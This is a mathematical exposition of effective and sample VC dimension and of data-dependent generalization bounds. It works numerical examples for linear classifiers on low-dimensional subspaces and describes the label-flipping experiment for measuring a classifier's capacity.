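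It remains to count labellings on a lucky double sample. The lemma in Vapnik and Chervonenkis already concerns a single sample, so it needs no worst case over the input space. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) has a neat form of it: a class shatters at least as many subsets of a finite set as it produces labellings on that set (the empty subset counts as shattered). If no shattered subset has more than $d$ points, the number of labellings is at most the number of subsets with $d$ points or fewer, which is at most $(2\mathrm{e}m/d)^d$. The second term is then at most $2(2\mathrm{e}m/d)^d\exp(-m\varepsilon^2/8)$, and doubling both terms gives

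$$P\big(\exists h \in H: |L(h) - \hat L_S(h)| > \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2q + 4\left(\frac{2\mathrm{e}m}{d}\right)^{d} \exp\!\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{8}\right).$$

Vapnik and Chervonenkis also handled unlucky double samples separately in their entropy proof, but they only needed the probability of such samples to tend to zero.

For a total failure probability $\delta$, the gap is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8}{m}\left(d \ln\frac{2\mathrm{e}m}{d} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta - 2q}\right)}.$$

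This requires $q < \delta/2$, so a 95% guarantee needs $q$ below 0.025. More data do not reduce the term $2q$, so a smaller failure probability requires choosing a smaller $q$ and accepting the resulting dimension.

### Linear classifiers on a subspace

Linear classifiers through the origin in 1,000 dimensions, $h(x) = \mathrm{sign}(w \cdot x)$, shatter a set of points exactly when the points are linearly independent. If the points are independent, the equations $w \cdot x_i = y_i$ have a solution for every choice of signs $y_i$. If they are dependent, some nontrivial combination $\sum a_i x_i$ is zero, and we can choose its signs so that at least one $a_i$ is negative. No classifier can then label the points with positive $a_i$ positive and those with negative $a_i$ negative, because that would make $\sum a_i (w \cdot x_i)$ greater than zero. The ordinary VC dimension is therefore 1,000,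 and $C(S)$ is the rank of the sample, the number of dimensions its inputs span.

Suppose all inputs lie in a 10-dimensional subspace. No sample can have rank above 10, so the effective VC dimension is at most 10 for every sample size, even with $q = 0$. At $m = 10{,}000$ and 95% confidence, using 10 instead of $d = 1{,}000$ in the formula lowers the bound on the gap from 1.79 to 0.27. With $d = 1{,}000$, a bound of 0.27 would require about 950,000 examples.

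Sauer's lemma gives away little here. Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical learning theory of structured data*, recall Thomas Cover's exact count from 1965. For $n$ points in $p$ dimensions, of which any $p$ or fewer are linearly independent, linear classifiers through the origin produce

$$2\sum_{j=0}^{p-1}\binom{n-1}{j}$$

labellings. Putting this count for $p = 10$ and 20,000 points into the bound gives a gap of 0.255, against 0.269 from the effective dimension. Pastore and colleagues observe that for such classifiers the VC entropy improves little on the growth function when the inputs fill the space. In 1,000 dimensions the exact count gives 1.78 instead of 1.79. Nearly all the gain in the example comes from the subspace.

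For convex sets and uniform inputs on a square, the loss is much larger. Pavel Valtr showed that $k$ uniform points in a square are in convex position with probability $\big[\binom{2k-2}{k-1}/k!\big]^2$. Multiplying this by the number of $k$-point subsets of 20,000 points gives the expected number of shattered sets of size $k$, which drops below 0.01 at $k = 181$. With $q = 0.01$, the effective VC dimension is therefore at most 180, while the ordinary VC dimension is infinite. This gives a gap of 0.91, compared with 0.41 from the limiting formula for the number of labellings. With $d = 180$, Sauer's lemma allows about $10^{446}$ labellings. The expected number of labellings is the sum over all $k$ of the expected numbers of shattered sets. It is only about $10^{83}$, which gives a gap of 0.39.

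### Stray inputs, and why $m$ points are not enough

Few real data sets respect a subspace exactly. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the inputs comes from a continuous distribution over all 1,000 dimensions and the rest stay in the subspace. Each stray input raises the rank by one until it reaches 1,000. The sample VC dimension of the double sample is then $10 + K$, up to that ceiling, where $K$ is the number of stray inputs and has a binomial distribution. With $m = 10{,}000$, $q = 0.01$ and 95% confidence overall:

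| Share of stray inputs | Effective VC dimension of 20,000 points | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.27 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 11 | 0.28 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 0.49 |
| 1 in 100 | 243 | 1.03 (vacuous) |
| All | 1,000 | 1.79 (vacuous) |

The ordinary VC dimension is 1,000 in every row. The choice of $q$ has little effect. In the fourth row, for example, $q = 0.001$ gives an effective dimension of 45 and a gap of 0.51.

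The same row shows the error in applying the definition to $m$ points. For 10,000 points the effective VC dimension is 28, and the formula would give a gap of 0.42. The proof does not support that figure, because it counts labellings on 20,000 points, which typically contain twice as many stray inputs.

A statement about $m$ points is still worth something. If the class shatters a subset of $S \cup S'$, it also shatters the part of that subset in $S$ and the part in $S'$, so $C(S \cup S') \le C(S) + C(S')$. If each half has sample VC dimension at most $d$ with probability at least $1-q$, the double sample has at most $2d$ with probability at least $1-2q$. The failure probability is then at most

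$$4q + 4\left(\frac{\mathrm{e}m}{d}\right)^{2d}\exp\!\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{8}\right).$$

With $d = 28$ this gives a gap of 0.56, which is valid but worse than the 0.49 from treating the double sample directly. In general the factor of 2 cannot be avoided, because convex sets shatter all $m$ points of a sample on a circle and all $2m$ points of a double sample on it.

Finding $C(S) = 28$ on the one sample in hand is weaker evidence, and turning it into a bound takes a further argument.

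### Noise off the subspace

Stray inputs raise the effective dimension gradually, but noise raises it all at once. If we add Gaussian noise of any size, even $10^{-9}$ relative to the signal, to every input in all 1,000 directions, any 1,000 inputs are linearly independent with probability 1. The effective VC dimension of the double sample then jumps from 10 to 1,000, and the bound returns to 1.79.

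The jump is partly a flaw in the definition, but it also reflects a real property of the class. However 1,000 noisy training inputs are labelled, some linear classifier fits them. If the labels are coin flips, it has no training errors and a true error of one half. A learner that minimises training error without restricting $w$ can end up with that classifier. The effective VC dimension ignores the very large components $w$ must have in the directions that contain only noise, which measures based on margins take into account.

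Another remedy is to change the class. In *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 600 images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels, and tested them on 600 more. In one experiment they kept only the leading principal components of the inputs, the directions in which the training images vary most. A linear classifier on $k$ fixed components has VC dimension $k$ whatever the noise. At the best setting, the capacity was a third of its nominal value and the test error was half that of the unrestricted classifier. However, the classical bound can't be applied directly with $d = k$ here, because Guyon and colleagues computed the components from the training inputs, so the reduced class depends on the sample. The bound does apply with $d = k$ if the components are computed from a separate set of unlabelled inputs.

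### Other quantities with the same name

**VC dimension on a likely region.** This version uses $d_R$, the VC dimension of the class on a region $R$ of the input space that has probability $1-\lambda$. The simplest way to get a bound from it is to require all $2m$ points to fall inside $R$, which happens with probability $(1-\lambda)^{2m}$. For this probability to be near 1, $\lambda$ must be well below $1/(2m)$. With $m = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, it is about 0.98, so the effective VC dimension is at most $d_R$ with $q = 0.02$, just small enough for a 95% guarantee. With $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ the probability falls to 0.82, and with $\lambda = 10^{-3}$ it falls to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$.

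A better argument exists when the region is known in advance. Count only the mistakes that a hypothesis makes inside $R$. On any double sample these form at most as many patterns as a class of VC dimension $d_R$ allows, so the classical bound applies to them without an unlucky event. Mistakes outside $R$ add at most $\lambda$ to the true error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis therefore satisfies

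$$L(h) \;\le\; \hat L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{8}{m}\left(d_R \ln\frac{2\mathrm{e}m}{d_R} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)} + \lambda.$$

If 1% of the inputs lie outside the subspace, this gives a bound of 0.28, compared with a vacuous 1.03 from the effective VC dimension. The value in the table was large because, under that method, a few inputs outside the subspace can increase the count of labellings for the whole sample.

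The region version also has a weakness, because it can be infinite even when the effective VC dimension on a sample is small. Under the uniform distribution on a square, every region of positive area contains small copies of every finite arrangement of points, including arbitrarily large ones in convex position. Convex sets therefore have infinite VC dimension on every such region, although their effective VC dimension on 20,000 sampled points is at most 180. Neither version works when the inputs are noisy, because noisy inputs lie exactly on the subspace with probability zero.

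The phrase "effective VC dimension" often refers to a number obtained by fitting experimental results. In *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine*, Vapnik, Levin and LeCun (1994) measure the largest difference between the error rates on two data sets, repeat this for data sets of various sizes, and fit a theoretical curve to the results. Guyon and colleagues had used this method before it was published, and called its output an effective VC dimension that depends on the input data, the architecture and the learning algorithm. A percentile of $C(S)$, by contrast, depends only on the class and the inputs.

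A fitted number also requires an assumption that the percentile does not. Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik (1994), in *On the Effective VC Dimension*, point out that the idea assumes error depends on sample size in the same algebraic form as in the VC bound. They think this assumption needs serious discussion, because the bound greatly overestimates the error. *Quantifying the Value of Constructive Induction, Knowledge, and Noise Filtering* (2026) goes further and defines the effective dimension of a learning problem as the $d$ that would best generate its observed learning curve, which can be between 0 and 1. This number describes the curve but does not by itself provide a bound.

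One also cannot simply substitute an estimate for $d$ in a bound, because the estimate fluctuates. For estimates of the ordinary VC dimension, McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds*, add a safety margin to the estimate and increase the failure probability by the chance that the estimate is off by more than that margin. This increase plays the same role as $2q$ above.

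"Effective VC dimension" is sometimes used loosely to refer to large margins or small weights. People sometimes say that a classifier with a large margin, one that keeps the training points well away from its boundary, has a low VC dimension. Win-Vector's *How sure are you that large margin implies low VC dimension?* objects that the standard definition does not easily encode margins, and that few readers have seen a rigorous proof of the claim. Antos, Kégl and colleagues (2002) treat margin-based bounds as a separate family, computed from the data and from how confidently a classifier labels each point.

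The difficulty is easiest to see with limits on the size of the weights. Guyon and colleagues also trained with weight decay, a penalty of strength $\gamma$ on the squared length of $w$, and assigned the result a capacity of

$$h' = \sum_i \frac{s_i}{s_i + \gamma},$$

where the $s_i$ measure how sharply the training loss curves in each principal direction. With products of pairs of pixels as inputs, their classifier had 66,049 weights and a capacity of only 196. They introduce the formula by analogy with removing weights, and restrict it to cases where the $s_i$ are widely spread. It does not count shattered points. Multiplying $w$ by a positive number leaves $\mathrm{sign}(w \cdot x)$ unchanged, so a cap on the length of $w$ rules out no labelling whatsoever. For the noisy subspace data, with ten $s_i$ equal to 1, the other 990 equal to $10^{-6}$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the formula (used outside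 its intended range) gives 10.0. The effective VC dimension is 1,000. The formula may well describe the trained classifier better, but putting 10 into the bound derived above would be a mistake.

### What the user has to know

Like VC entropy, the effective VC dimension depends on $D$, which the learner usually does not know. Bottou (2014) argues in *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate* that no statistical test can establish that a data set consists of independent draws from one distribution, and that this distribution cannot be identified from the data.

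Sometimes the user can bound the dimension of the inputs from knowledge of how they are produced, without estimating it from the sample. If a program computes 1,000 features as linear combinations of ten measurements, every input lies in a subspace of at most ten dimensions, whatever the distribution of the measurements. When all inputs share the same values in $k$ of their $p$ coordinates, Pastore and colleagues use Cover's count with $p-k$ in place of $p$, although the inputs span one more dimension if the shared values are not all zero. Without such knowledge, the user needs an estimate of the dimension and a theorem that allows for the error in that estimate.

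Knowledge of $D$ can also improve the exponential factor in a bound. Vayatis and Azencott (1999), in *Distribution-Dependent Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds*, call effective VC dimension "a distribution-dependent index" but keep the ordinary dimension in their own theorem. They start from the best exponent possible for all distributions, $-2m\varepsilon^2$, and show that it improves when no hypothesis has a true error near one half. If all true errors are at most 0.1, for example, the factor 2 becomes roughly 5.6 for small $\varepsilon$ and large $m$. This rarely helps with linear classifiers through the origin, because turning $w$ gradually into $-w$ changes the true error from $L$ to $1-L$, which passes through one half if the change is continuous. The theorem also leaves its leading constant unspecified, so its bound cannot be compared numerically with the 0.27.

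If the user already holds the inputs of the test examples, there is a way around $D$ altogether. Bottou takes a fixed set of $2m$ examples, splits it at random into a training half and a test half, and bounds the difference between the two error rates. The sample VC dimension of all $2m$ inputs is then an ordinary number, which the user can compute in the linear case by finding a rank. No ghost sample and no $q$ are needed, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the split the difference is at most

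$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\left(d\ln\frac{2\mathrm{e}m}{d} + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)}.$$

For the subspace example, this is 0.13. The guarantee is narrower because it covers only those test examples. Bottou notes that a bound on the true error would cover all new examples from the same distribution.

### When the distribution changes

Suppose we train a classifier on inputs in the subspace and then apply it to inputs outside the subspace. Let $u$ be a vector in the subspace, $e$ a unit vector orthogonal to the subspace, and $c$ a large number. The classifiers with weights $u + ce$ and $u - ce$ agree on every input in the subspace, so they have the same training error and the same true error under $D$. If each new input is an old one shifted by $e$, the first classifier labels nearly all of them positive and the second labels nearly all of them negative. If the correct labels for the new inputs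 are all positive, the first classifier's error is near 0 and the second's is near 1. The bound of 0.27 holds for both classifiers under $D$ but does not limit the error of either on the new inputs.

The classical bound fails in this situation too. The two bounds differ when the application moves to a new distribution $D'$ and the user retrains on fresh data from it. The classical bound still holds, and with a million examples it guarantees a gap of at most 0.26 for all 1,000 dimensions under any $D'$. The effective VC dimension of 10 was established for $D$, so the user has to establish it again for $D'$.

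Suppose no event's probability differs by more than $\tau$ between $D$ and $D'$. If only the test data change, the true error of any hypothesis rises by at most $\tau$, so $\tau = 0.01$ raises the bound from 0.27 to 0.28. If the training data change as well, the probability of an unlucky double sample can rise from $q$ to as much as $q + 2m\tau$. With $m = 10{,}000$ examples, a $\tau$ of one in a million adds up to 0.02 to this probability. A $\tau$ of 0.01 allows 1% of inputs to be stray, and the table's bound is vacuous in that case. The region argument still gives a bound of 0.28, because the subspace has probability at least 0.99 under $D'$.

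## Computing the complexity term from the training sample

Suppose 10,000 training inputs in 1,000 dimensions have rank 28. For linear classifiers, this rank is the sample VC dimension $C(S)$. The classical proof also involves a ghost sample, a second sample from the same distribution that the learner never observes and whose rank might be higher. The observed rank limits the ghost sample's rank only if $C(S)$ rarely falls far below its mean. Boucheron and colleagues proved that it rarely does, for any class and distribution, and that the same holds for $\log_2 T(S)$. From this they derived a bound on the true error in which the learner can, in principle, compute every term.

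### How far a sample strays from the mean

Let $Z$ be a nonnegative number computed from $m$ independent examples, and let $Z_i$ be its value when example $i$ is deleted. The theorem has two conditions:

$$0 \le Z - Z_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{m} (Z - Z_i) \le Z.$$

No single example may matter much, and the effects of all the single deletions may add up to no more than $Z$ itself. If $\mu$ is the mean of $Z$, then for every $t > 0$

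$$P(Z \le \mu - t) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\mu}\right), \qquad P(Z \ge \mu + t) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\mu + 2t/3}\right).$$

Typical deviations are therefore of order $\sqrt{\mu}$. McDiarmid's older bounded-difference inequality uses only the condition that changing one example changes $Z$ by at most 1. Its bound is $\exp(-2t^2/m)$, which gives deviations of order $\sqrt{m}$. For $m = 10{,}000$ and $\mu = 20$, the new inequality shows that $Z$ falls 11 or more below its mean with probability at most 5%. McDiarmid's inequality gives the same 5% bound only for a fall of 122, which is useless because $Z$ is nonnegative and its mean is 20.

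The proof compares $Z$ with a Poisson variable, the usual model for a count of rare independent events. Massart (2000), in *Some Applications of Concentration Inequalities to Statistics*, gives a short account of it. The two conditions imply that, for every real $\lambda$,

$$\ln \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{e}^{\lambda(Z-\mu)}\big] \le \mu\,(\mathrm{e}^{\lambda} - \lambda - 1),$$

and the right-hand side is the exact value for a Poisson variable with mean $\mu$. Markov's inequality, with the best choice of $\lambda$, then gives tail bounds slightly stronger than the two above.

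### The sample VC dimension

The sample VC dimension satisfies both conditions because it is a configuration function, meaning the size of the largest subset of the sample that has some hereditary property. A property is hereditary if every subset of a set with the property also has it. Shattering is hereditary because a class that produces every labelling of a set also produces every labelling of each of its subsets.

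Let $W$ be a largest shattered subset of the sample. Deleting an example outside $W$ leaves $C(S)$ unchanged, since $W$ is still there. Deleting an example in $W$ lowers $C(S)$ by at most 1, since the class still shatters the rest of $W$. Since $W$ has $C(S)$ examples, the decreases from deleting each example separately add up to at most $C(S)$.

Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities Using the Entropy Method*, quote an earlier result of Michel Talagrand that bounds the lower tail of configuration functions by $2\exp(-t^2/(4M))$, where $M$ is the median. Their newer bound drops the leading 2, replaces the 4 in the denominator with 2, and uses the mean instead of the median. The mean is easier to combine with other estimates.

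The lower tail turns an observed value into an upper limit on the unknown mean. Solving the inequality for $\mu$ shows that, with probability at least $1-q$,

$$\mu \;\le\; C(S) + a + \sqrt{a^2 + 2a\,C(S)}, \qquad a = \ln(1/q).$$

For a rank of 28 and $q = 0.01$, the limit is 49.3. The mean for the double sample is at most twice that, because $C(S \cup S') \le C(S) + C(S')$. The upper tail for 20,000 points then shows that the rank of a double sample is at most 130 with probability at least 99%. A single sample of rank 28 therefore gives 99% confidence that the effective VC dimension of 20,000 points is at most 130 for $q = 0.01$. A user who knew that one input in 1,000 lies outside a 10-dimensional subspace could have used 41 instead of 130.

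An example from the 1999 paper shows that some margin of this kind is unavoidable. Each input is 0 with probability $1 - c/m$ and takes each whole-number value from 1 to $m^2$ with probability $c/m^3$. The class consists of all subsets of the nonzero values, so its VC dimension is $m^2$, or 100 million for $m = 10{,}000$. It cannot shatter the point 0, so $C(S)$ is the number of distinct nonzero inputs in the sample, which is approximately Poisson with mean $c$ for large $m$.

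With $c = 3$, a sample has more than eight distinct nonzero inputs only about 0.4% of the time, but about 5% of the time it has none, and the sample VC dimension is then 0. The stronger form of the lower-tail bound gives $\mathrm{e}^{-\mu}$ as an upper bound on the probability that $Z = 0$. This is exactly the Poisson value, so no general theorem can have a better exponent. The simplified form gives 22% here instead of 5%.

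### The logarithm of the shatter count

Let $H(S) = \log_2 T(S)$, where $T(S)$ is the number of distinct labellings the hypothesis class produces on the sample $S$. The mean of $H(S)$ is the VC entropy. If one example is deleted, each labelling of the remaining examples extends to it in at most two ways, so the deletion at most halves the count and lowers $H(S)$ by at most 1. The second condition is less obvious, because no small subset of the sample accounts for the whole count.

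Boucheron and colleagues verify it with an inequality from information theory. Choose one of the $T(S)$ labellings uniformly at random and call it $Y = (Y_1, \ldots, Y_m)$. The Shannon entropy of a random variable measures its uncertainty in bits, and for a uniform choice among $T(S)$ possibilities it equals $\log_2 T(S)$. Write $Y^{(i)}$ for $Y$ without its $i$-th label. Han's inequality relates the entropy $\mathrm{h}$ of the whole to the entropies of these shortened versions:

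$$\mathrm{h}(Y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{h}\big(Y^{(i)}\big).$$

The shortened labelling takes at most $T(S_i)$ values, where $S_i$ is the sample without example $i$. Its entropy is therefore at most $H(S_i)$, since the uniform distribution maximises entropy on a finite set. Hence $(m-1)H(S) \le \sum_i H(S_i)$, which rearranges to $\sum_i [H(S) - H(S_i)] \le H(S)$.

Thresholds on two points illustrate the condition. The class produces three labellings, so $H(S) = 1.58$. Deleting either point leaves two labellings and lowers $H(S)$ by 0.58, and the two drops add up to 1.17.

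The comparison between VC entropy and annealed entropy follows from the same Poisson estimate. Put $Z = H(S)$ and $\lambda = \ln 2$, so that $\mathrm{e}^{\lambda Z}$ is $T(S)$. The estimate becomes

$$\ln \mathbb{E}[T(S)] \;\le\; \mu \ln 2 + \mu\,(2 - \ln 2 - 1) \;=\; \mu \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\log_2 T(S)].$$

Dividing by $\ln 2$ gives the factor of 1.44 between the two entropies.

This answered a question in Vapnik's 1995 book *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*. Vapnik used the VC entropy per example to decide whether a learner that minimises training error is consistent, meaning that its true error approaches the lowest in the class. For fast convergence, where failure probabilities shrink exponentially in the sample size, he used the annealed entropy per example. He left open whether the VC entropy per example could tend to zero while the annealed entropy per example did not. It cannot,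 because the two entropies differ by at most a constant factor.

### The empirical bound

The theorem of Boucheron and colleagues for classification is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the hypothesis $h$ that the learner selects satisfies

$$L(h) \;\le\; \hat L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{6 \ln T(S)}{m}} + 5\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The proof begins with a sharper version of the classical inequality. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, state it as

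$$P\big(\exists h \in H: L(h) - \hat L_S(h) > \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 4\,\mathbb{E}[T(S \cup S')]\,\mathrm{e}^{-m\varepsilon^2}.$$

The exponent is eight times the one in the 1971 argument. A factor of 4 comes from a more careful bound on the ghost error, which is at least the true error minus $1/m$ with probability at least one half. The errors on the two halves then differ by almost the whole gap $\varepsilon$ instead of only $\varepsilon/2$. The remaining factor of 2 comes from a tighter inequality for sampling without replacement, since the error on a random half of a fixed set varies less than the error on the same number of independent draws.

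The next step replaces the double sample with a single one:

$$\ln \mathbb{E}[T(S \cup S')] \;\le\; 2\ln \mathbb{E}[T(S)] \;\le\; \frac{2}{\ln 2}\,\mathbb{E}[\ln T(S)] \;\le\; 3\,\mathbb{E}[\ln T(S)].$$

The first inequality holds because $T(S \cup S') \le T(S)\,T(S')$ and the two samples are independent. The second is the comparison of entropies. Therefore, with probability at least $1 - 4\mathrm{e}^{-mu^2}$, every gap in the class is at most $\sqrt{3\,\mathbb{E}[\ln T(S)]/m} + u$.

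This expression still contains an unknown mean. The lower-tail bound also applies to $\ln T(S)$, which is a fixed fraction of $H(S)$. With $\mu$ now the mean of $\ln T(S)$ and a deviation of $\mu/2 + t$, it gives

$$P\big(\mathbb{E}[\ln T(S)] > 2\ln T(S) + 2t\big) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu/2 + t)^2}{2\mu}\right) \;\le\; \mathrm{e}^{-t/2}.$$

Doubling the observed value and adding $2t$ therefore almost always gives at least the mean, and the doubling turns the 3 into a 6. The proof then takes $t = 2\ln(2/\delta)$ and $u = \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/m}$, and splits the square root of a sum into two square roots. The coefficient of the last term is $\sqrt{12} + 1 \approx 4.46$, which the theorem rounds up to 5. The 1999 text omits the leading 4 from the sharper inequality, but the rounding compensates for this whenever $\delta$ is below 0.72.

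Other constants are possible. Bartlett and colleagues prove a similar theorem with $12\ln T(S) + \ln 4$ under the first root and a slower exponential rate, so theirs is weaker. One can also tighten the argument above. Since $(\mu/2 + t)^2$ is at least $2\mu t$, the last probability is at most $\mathrm{e}^{-t}$, and there is no need to split the root. With the leading 4 restored, the penalty becomes

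$$\sqrt{\frac{6\,[\ln T(S) + \ln(2/\delta)]}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(8/\delta)}{m}}.$$

### Results for 10,000 examples

Thresholds on a line can label 10,000 distinct inputs in 10,001 ways, and the natural logarithm of 10,001 is 9.2. At 95% confidence, the two terms of the theorem are 0.074 and 0.096, so the true error exceeds the training error by at most 0.17.

Suppose that linear classifiers in 1,000 dimensions are trained on inputs that span only a 10-dimensional subspace, so the inputs have rank 10. The user does not need to know that the subspace exists. Sauer's lemma, applied to the sample itself, limits $\ln T(S)$ to 79, which gives a bound of 0.31. Cover's formula for the number of labellings lowers the bound only to 0.30.

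The table compares these values with two other bounds, both from the sharper inequality. One requires knowledge of the distribution, and the other uses only the growth function or VC dimension. The third row is for the sample of rank 28, which has stray inputs. The last row is for a sample from the Poisson example with $c = 3$ that has three distinct nonzero inputs.

| Case | Empirical bound | Distribution known | Worst case |
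|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0.17 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Inputs of rank 10 in 1,000 dimensions | 0.31 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| Inputs of rank 28 in 1,000 dimensions | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Subsets of the numbers 1 to 100 million | 0.13 | 0.032 | Vacuous |

On equal terms, using the sample halves the bound for 1,000 dimensions, from 0.63 to 0.31. The worst-case bound was 1.79 under the 1971 exponent, so most of the fall from 1.79 to 0.31 would have come from comparing different inequalities. For thresholds, using the sample makes the bound more than four times as large. Every sample of distinct inputs has the same count, so the sample adds no information about the class, but the bound must still allow for the possibility that the sample was lucky. With 1,000 features and this sample size, the empirical bound is smaller than the worst-case bound only if the rank is 82 or less.

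The tighter version of the penalty gives 0.11 for thresholds and 0.25 for rank 10. Using the sample VC dimension gives still tighter bounds for the two linear cases. A rank of 28 certified an effective dimension of 130 for the double sample, which gives a gap of 0.28 under the sharper inequality. The same calculation for rank 10 gives an effective dimension of 73 and a gap of 0.22. Of the 5% total failure probability, 1% covers the estimate of the mean, 2% covers unlucky double samples and 2% covers the exponential term.

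The theorem also extends to a sequence of classes $H_1, H_2, \ldots$ that the user lists in advance, such as polynomial classifiers of increasing degree. Replacing the last term with

$$6\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta) + 2\ln k}{m}}$$

for class $H_k$ makes the bound hold for all the classes at once, because the sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is less than 2. The learner can then choose the class with the smallest bound. For the tenth class the last term is 0.17 instead of 0.096. Boucheron and colleagues point out that earlier theorems of this kind had much more involved proofs.

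### Conditions for validity

The examples must be independent draws from one distribution. Suppose a data set of 10,000 examples consists of 1,000 independent draws, each appearing ten times. Thresholds produce 1,001 labellings on it, with or without the copies, and the formula with $m = 10{,}000$ gives a bound of 0.16. But the copies add no information, so the correct sample size is 1,000, which gives a bound of 0.51. The concentration inequality does not require the examples to have the same distribution, but the ghost-sample argument does.

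The user must also fix the class before seeing the data. A class containing only the rule that memorises the training labels has a shatter count of 1, so the formula would bound that rule's true error by 0.10, even though the true error can be 1. Bounding the error for a class chosen after looking at the sample requires a different theorem.

The count must cover every hypothesis in the class, including those the learning algorithm would never return. If tiny noise in all 1,000 directions raises the rank of the training inputs from 10 to 1,000, the empirical bound rises to about 1.5, even if the learner still returns a classifier that ignores the noise. The worst-case bound of 0.63 is then smaller. A user may compute both bounds and take the smaller, provided their failure probabilities sum to at most $\delta$.

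### Counting the labellings

For most classes, computing $T(S)$ is the main practical obstacle. Thresholds and linear classifiers are unusually easy because a formula gives the exact count or an upper limit. Listing the labellings is rarely feasible. With a sample VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 examples, Sauer's lemma gives an upper bound of about $2 \times 10^{34}$ labellings.

Bartlett and colleagues suggest using $C(S)$ instead, through the inequality $T(S) \le (m+1)^{C(S)}$, but they note that $C(S)$ is itself very hard to compute in general. Replacing either quantity with an upper limit keeps the bound valid, but a computer search for shattered subsets gives only a lower limit on $C(S)$. If it finds a shattered set of 28 points, $C(S)$ is at least 28, but the search may have missed a larger set.

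Lugosi and Nobel (1998) had already measured complexity from data in another way in *Adaptive Model Selection Using Empirical Complexities*. They use half of the examples to build a cover of each class, a finite set of rules that approximates every rule in the class on those examples. They use the other half to choose a rule from the cover. Because the second half is independent of the cover, the cover can be treated as a finite list fixed in advance, and its size determines the penalty. The chosen rule's expected error is within constant factors of what their bound would give if the distribution-dependent complexities were known. But finding a smallest cover is hard too, and they acknowledge that their estimate is not computationally feasible in general.

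The VC entropy can also be estimated indirectly, by computing a different complexity measure and converting it. Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2014), in *A deep connection between the vapnik-chervonenkis entropy and the rademacher complexity*, derive a range for the VC entropy from the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can match random signs on the sample. Computing it requires searching for the best match to randomly chosen labellings instead of counting all the labellings the class can produce.

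## Measuring effective capacity by experiment

Counting labellings is infeasible for most classes, but training a classifier is routine and provides evidence about capacity. A rich class contains hypotheses that do well on one half of a sample and badly on the other, while a very limited class does not. In 1994, Vapnik, Levin and LeCun fitted a curve to measurements of the largest difference in error between the two halves, and interpreted the curve's one free parameter as the capacity.

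### Flipping labels to find the largest difference

Split $2n$ labelled examples into halves $S$ and $S'$ of $n$ examples each. The method measures

$$\xi(n) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{h \in H}\big(\hat L_{S'}(h) - \hat L_S(h)\big)\Big].$$

Trying every hypothesis is impossible, but ordinary training can do the search. Reverse every label in $S'$, merge the halves and train on all $2n$ examples. A hypothesis that gets a reversed label wrong gets the original label right, so its training error on the merged set is

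$$\hat e = \tfrac12\big[\hat L_S(h) + 1 - \hat L_{S'}(h)\big], \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \hat L_{S'}(h) - \hat L_S(h) = 1 - 2\hat e.$$

The hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the merged set therefore has the largest difference between the halves. If it gets 40% of the merged set wrong, the difference is 0.2. The experimenter averages this over many pairs of half-samples and repeats the process for other values of $n$. (The same difference can also serve directly as a penalty, without a fitted curve.)

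The search is exact only if training reaches the lowest possible error. If training stops short of that, the measured difference and the estimated capacity are both too small. For a neural network, the result therefore describes the network together with its training method.

### The curve and its fit

Let $\tau = n/d$ be the number of examples in each half per unit of capacity. As McDonald and colleagues give it, the curve is $g(\tau) = 1$ for $\tau < 1/2$, and otherwise

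$$g(\tau) = 0.16\,\frac{\ln(2\tau)+1}{\tau - 0.14927}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{1.2\,(\tau - 0.14927)}{\ln(2\tau)+1}} + 1\right).$$

The curve joins two theoretical limits on $\xi(n)$. The limit for small $\tau$ is proportional to $(\ln(2\tau)+1)/\tau$, and the limit for large $\tau$ is proportional to the square root of that expression. Vapnik, Levin and LeCun found the constants 0.16 and 1.2 numerically, and chose a third, 0.14927, so that the two pieces of the curve meet at $\tau = 1/2$. At that point the merged sample has $d$ examples, which the class may shatter, meaning that it can label them in every possible way. The estimated capacity is the $d$ that minimises the sum of squared differences between the curve and the measured averages.

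Suppose the average difference is 0.194 for half-samples of 100 examples. The curve takes this value at $\tau = 10$, so the estimated capacity is $100/10 = 10$. If the measurement is 10% too high, at 0.213, the estimate becomes 11.8, which is 18% too high. Half-samples smaller than $d/2$ are little use for estimating $d$, because the curve is flat there.

McDonald and colleagues report that the method recovered the known VC dimension of linear classifiers, $p+1$ for $p$ features and an intercept, regardless of how the data were generated. That result can hold only when the inputs span the feature space. For linear classifiers with 1,000 features on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace, the experiment would give about 10.

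The good fit also depends on how the classifier is trained. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, the labels are coin flips, and the learner fits a linear function to the labels by least squares and classifies by its sign. For large $d$, the expected difference between the halves is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within $1/\sqrt{2\tau-1}$ of zero, which is close to the fitted curve.

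| Examples per half, divided by $d$ | Fitted curve | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
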